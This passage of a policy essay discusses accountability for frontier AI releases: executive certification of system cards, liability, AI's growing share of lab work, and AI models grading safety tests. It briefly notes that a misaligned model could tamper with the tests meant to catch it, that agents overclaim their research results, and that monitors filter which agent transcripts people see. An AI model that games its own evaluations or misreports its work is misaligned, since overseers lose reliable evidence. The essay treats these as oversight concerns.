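4. the card lists important tests that staff planned but did not finish, and serious objections that testers raised;
5. they have checked that bad results and dissent reach them, and have told the board about any weakness in that process.

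The third and fourth points would have mattered for GPT-5.5, because SecureBio had tested slightly different versions and had not settled how strong the safeguards were. OpenAI disclosed both facts, so its executives could have signed. The signature would have identified a person who knew the question was open and chose not to wait for an answer.

The chief executive should sign, because they can vouch for the decision and the flow of information. They usually can't vouch for the tests, so a second signer should be the executive who oversees the evaluations and, as in the EU's plan, does not run research or products. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already decide together, so they would be natural signers if the officer met that condition. Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, could have certified that a card matched what colleagues had provided,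 but not that their tests were sound.

Each test leader would give the second signer a short statement of what the team had tested and what it had not. In the nerve agent case, the evaluator would write "refusals tested in English only". The manager could still approve the release, but could not later claim to have been unaware that other languages were untested.

The words "to their knowledge" are necessary. Suppose 20 test leaders each have a 98% chance of reporting every important gap in their work. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 reports are complete is 0.98^20, or 67%. An executive who guaranteed completeness would be wrong about a third of the time, even with careful staff.

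Several things could still go wrong:

- **Scapegoating.** A company could give the signature to a middling employee with a grand title and dismiss that person after a disaster. The signer therefore needs the power to delay a release, and the chief executive must sign too. The British test of reasonable steps would protect someone who asked the right questions and got false answers.
- **Defensive paperwork.** Lawyers might fill the card with so many warnings that readers could no longer find the important ones. Test leaders might also spend their time documenting checks instead of making them. Limiting the certificate to a few specific statements would help, but probably wouldn't prevent this entirely.
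- **Hiding bad news from the signer.** Staff may protect a boss by keeping a worrying result out of the file, and the boss may prefer it that way. The fifth statement makes this riskier, though Scrushy's acquittal suggests how hard it is to prove what a chief executive knew.
- **Testing less.** A company can avoid reporting a bad result by never running the test, much as executives kept their accounts accurate while distorting the business. The certificate would need a minimum list of tests, set by someone other than the signers.

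The last problem worries me most in principle, but the certificate can at least expose it if the list of tests is public.

### Should companies alone be liable?

There is a good case for holding the company liable rather than its employees. The company chooses the schedule, hires the testers and takes the profits, and it can pay victims far more than any employee could. If it has to pay for all the harm it does, it has a strong reason to discipline whoever was careless, and it knows better than a court who that was. Personal penalties might drive cautious people out of safety jobs and leave those jobs to people who worry less. They could also make staff less willing to report mistakes. Anthropic's blameless approach to its 2026 incidents was meant to encourage such reports.

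This argument depends on the company facing close to the full cost. Suppose that releasing a model a month early is worth $30 million, and that a regulator has a one in ten chance of proving a violation. A fine of $1 million then has an expected cost of $100,000, too little to deter the company. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. Its expected cost is $60 million, enough to make waiting worthwhile. The real expected cost could be lower, because regulators seldom impose the maximum, or higher, because a company could face several fines at once.

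Even a large fine on a company may not affect the person who took the risk. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?*, point out that a company can do little worse to an employee than dismiss them. Dismissal hardly deters an executive who stands to make a fortune from a launch or plans to leave soon anyway.

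The reply supports adding a narrow personal duty better than it supports replacing company liability. The company should pay for the harm, including harm from honest mistakes. An individual should face penalties only for knowingly signing a false statement, or for failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether it was true. Executives who preferred not to know would be at greater risk under that rule than careful safety staff, who would have little to fear.

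A developer could adopt a signature requirement without waiting for a new law. California can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, so if the developer wrote the requirement into its framework, the Attorney General could enforce it. If the developer later dropped the requirement, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days. However, the risk of fines also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

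## Does it matter that AI now does much of the work?

An executive who signs a system card needs staff to explain what they tested and what they left out. At the leading developers, AI now does much of the work those staff would have to describe.

| Developer | Figure published in autumn 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 90% in September | Code contributions |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% in August | Research and development work |
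| Google DeepMind | About 88% still needed a person to steer or contribute | Code changes |
| OpenAI | Agents finished 46% without help | Research tasks lasting two to four hours |

The 90% figure comes from an October securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). It doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. Anthropic also reported in the filing that daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would now account for about 2% of their own total, so Claude's share could pass 90% even if no engineer wrote less.

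People often misread such figures. In August, a viral post misreported an earlier figure of 80% as the share of Anthropic's engineers who had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) pointed out that the figure described code, not headcount. A 90% share also doesn't make engineers ten times as productive. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that the gain would be less than twofold, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Engineers also do more than write code. If writing code took 40% of their time and AI removed nine tenths of that, they would get through about 1.6 times as much work.

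Google DeepMind instead measured human involvement. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code too, but that only about 12% of code changes went through without a person steering or contributing. So the two companies may work in much the same way.

The 26% is the most ambitious of these measurements. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

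1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded the results on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

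"Leading" is the second-highest grade, meaning that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. No category reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) puts the share led by Claude in March at 1%. Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise, but the exact figure is Claude's own estimate of how much work it leads, and a second copy of Claude may well share the first one's biases.

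*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI described people as "still central to AI development".

### What outsiders could check

Until recently, almost all of this evidence came from the companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "patchy, voluntary releases of information" in *When AI Builds AI*. METR, which is also investigating Claude's intrusions, has now spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was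 much of the reason.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rivals. METR could still disclose the redactions and which conclusions they affected.

In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That sounds lower than METR's estimate, but both can be right, because METR compared this year with last year, when Anthropic also had fewer chips and weaker methods. Staff surveys are a poor way to settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was little use as evidence of risk, because of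 its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

AI is still much weaker at running a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a reason to be careful with any report an AI system writes about its own work.

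### Models that test models

AI's role in the work matters most for accountability when it includes safety testing. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that AI does some of this testing. In one audit, a model posed as a user and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and another model scored the conversations. Under time pressure, staff also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could tamper with the tests meant to catch it, but did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

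That is an unusually candid disclosure, and the practice is clearly useful, because a model can read a hundred thousand transcripts in the weeks before a release and no team of people could. But the person who signs for the result is then vouching for the grader as well as the test. If the grader misses the same faults as the model under test, a clean score is weak evidence that the model is safe. The person can also now blame the AI for a mistake, an excuse Nissenbaum called "blaming the computer."

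The state laws described earlier don't appear to require developers to disclose which tests an AI model ran or graded, or whether one drafted the system card, so a developer that doesn't mention using AI for this work may have used it a great deal or not at all.

Monitoring depends on AI even more heavily. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. One automated system checks each action before an agent takes it, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another reviews finished work. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes the 50 most urgent to people. Human reviewers therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and someone has to be accountable for how the system chooses which ones they see.

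### Why a model can't be an author

Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, a few papers listed it as an author. Journals soon ruled this out, mainly because a model can't be held accountable for the work, rather than because it contributes too little. A model could arguably meet the first two of ICMJE's four conditions for authorship, since it can analyse data and draft text. It could even produce a sentence approving the final version, which is the third condition. But it fails the fourth, accountability, because nobody can discipline it or make it return a grant, and the company may have withdrawn it by the time a question comes up. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, added in 2023 that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

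ICMJE requires authors to disclose how they used AI and holds them responsible for whatever it produced, including any invented references.

Technical reports have also credited people rather than AI, although the rule does not bind them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report noted that the model had helped with wording, formatting and style, but did not list it as a contributor. In 2026, the reports on Kimi K3 and K2-Horizon still credited people. AI's share of the work tends to appear elsewhere, as a company-wide percentage.

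Crediting only people shows readers who can answer questions, but it omits the work that models did. Readers can't tell from a company-wide figure for AI's share of the work whether a person or a model graded the biology tests. Since a credit list records work without assigning accountability, a developer could name the model and version used for each task, next to the person who checked its output. Listing the model alone would be worse than leaving it out, because readers wouldn't know whom to ask about the work.

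### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was whether solutions to these equations can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 of the company's AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

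The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, which raised the possibility that the method had reached OpenAI's model through his prompts. OpenAI says the prompts could not have influenced the model. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) also covers the dispute.

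In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which the mathematician Terence Tao described in a post that month. The proof also relied heavily on AI, but it shows that the equations can break down with no outside force. This is good evidence that the pair had serious ideas about the problem, though it doesn't show where OpenAI's ideas came from.

Mathematicians usually settle disputes over who had an idea first with letters, drafts and the memories of the people involved. Here, 10,000 agents did the searching, and asking them what they knew would be pointless. It would be more useful to ask people whether anyone at OpenAI knew of the method and, if so, whether they put any hint of it into the agents' instructions, and whether Buckmaster's prompts entered any data that the model learned from or could look up. Records could probably answer both questions, but OpenAI holds most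 of them. Findings from an independent reviewer with access to the instructions and data logs would be more convincing than another denial or accusation.

A computer has checked the proof, so nobody needs to trust OpenAI that it is correct. The dispute is only about credit. A safety evaluation can't be checked this way, because no program can verify that a model is safe to release. If agents ran the tests, the public would depend on a person to explain why the results should be believed.

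### Will human teams shrink?

Three studies from 2026 ask whether scientific teams have changed since ChatGPT appeared. None of them studies model developers.

In their study of *PLOS ONE*, Bianchini and Coroama found that the average team fell from 6.62 authors in 2018–2019 to 6.23 in 2024–2025. After they allowed for team size, field and the authors' experience, the share of a team credited with developing ideas and methods was 2.6 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, and the share credited with writing was 2.7 points lower. In a team of ten, that is about a quarter of a person fewer per task. Nearly all the change came from newly formed teams, while groups whose members had all published together before hardly changed how they divided the work.

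A second study, *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much of the text in 144,930 papers from the PLoS and Nature journals had been modified by a language model. It then paired papers showing strong signs of AI with similar papers showing weak signs. In the PLoS journals, papers with strong signs averaged 5.81 authors, compared with 6.07 for those with weak signs. The gap was about the same size in the Nature journals but could have been due to chance. It is also unclear whether AI use led to smaller teams, because small teams have more reason to use AI for help with writing. The method can also misclassify professional editing as AI.

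*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed author contribution statements from 137,120 papers. The average number of roles per author fell from 4.78 in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025, and co-authors' roles overlapped less. The share of papers that credited someone with validation rose from 54.1% to 55.2%, while the share that credited someone with supervision fell.

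The first and third studies agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. About 94% of the papers in the third come from PLOS journals, so the two samples probably overlap heavily. Neither study has a comparison group of scientists without access to AI, and the pandemic disrupted collaboration in the same years.

Even if AI caused all of these changes, they amount to less than one person in a team of six. Unlike a group of co-authors, a developer employs people for years, and when its engineers become more productive, it may attempt more work instead of employing fewer people. The number of people credited on frontier models kept growing into 2025, when AI was already writing a good deal of code. A large fall in team size is possible, but there is little sign of one yet.

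### Fewer people to ask, or fewer who know?

One advantage of smaller teams would be clearer accountability. If three people and several hundred AI agents built a model's safety filters, an outsider would have three people to ask about them, and none of the three could assume that another department had handled a problem.

But those three people might not know the answer, because they may not have time to read what the agents produce. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent four hours a day reviewing ten changes, or 24 minutes on each. With 45 times as many changes, the same four hours would allow about 32 seconds each. AI can review the changes first, but then the engineer is approving a summary. One Anthropic employee, whom Winsome Marketing quotes from a company report, wrote of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

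Colleagues also become less able to check each other. When two people work on the same test, either can notice the other's mistake. If each works alone with a set of agents, the agents may be the only ones who have seen the details. The narrower roles in scientific papers are weak evidence that people are working this way.

The second worry is more serious for frontier models. Outsiders already know from OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules which one or two offices decide on a release, so a smaller staff wouldn't make the decision-makers easier to identify. But the decision-makers lack reliable knowledge of how the tests went, and they will have even less if fewer people have first-hand experience of the tests. Accountability requires people to explain their decisions as well as bear the consequences, and someone who didn't understand a decision can only do the second.

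Developers can use AI for testing and still give the signers evidence they can rely on. Each test leader's short statement could include which model ran the test, which model graded it and how many of the results a person read. An executive would learn far more from "Claude graded 5,000 answers and we checked 50" than from a pass rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could read another 50 randomly chosen answers and see whether they agreed with the grader.
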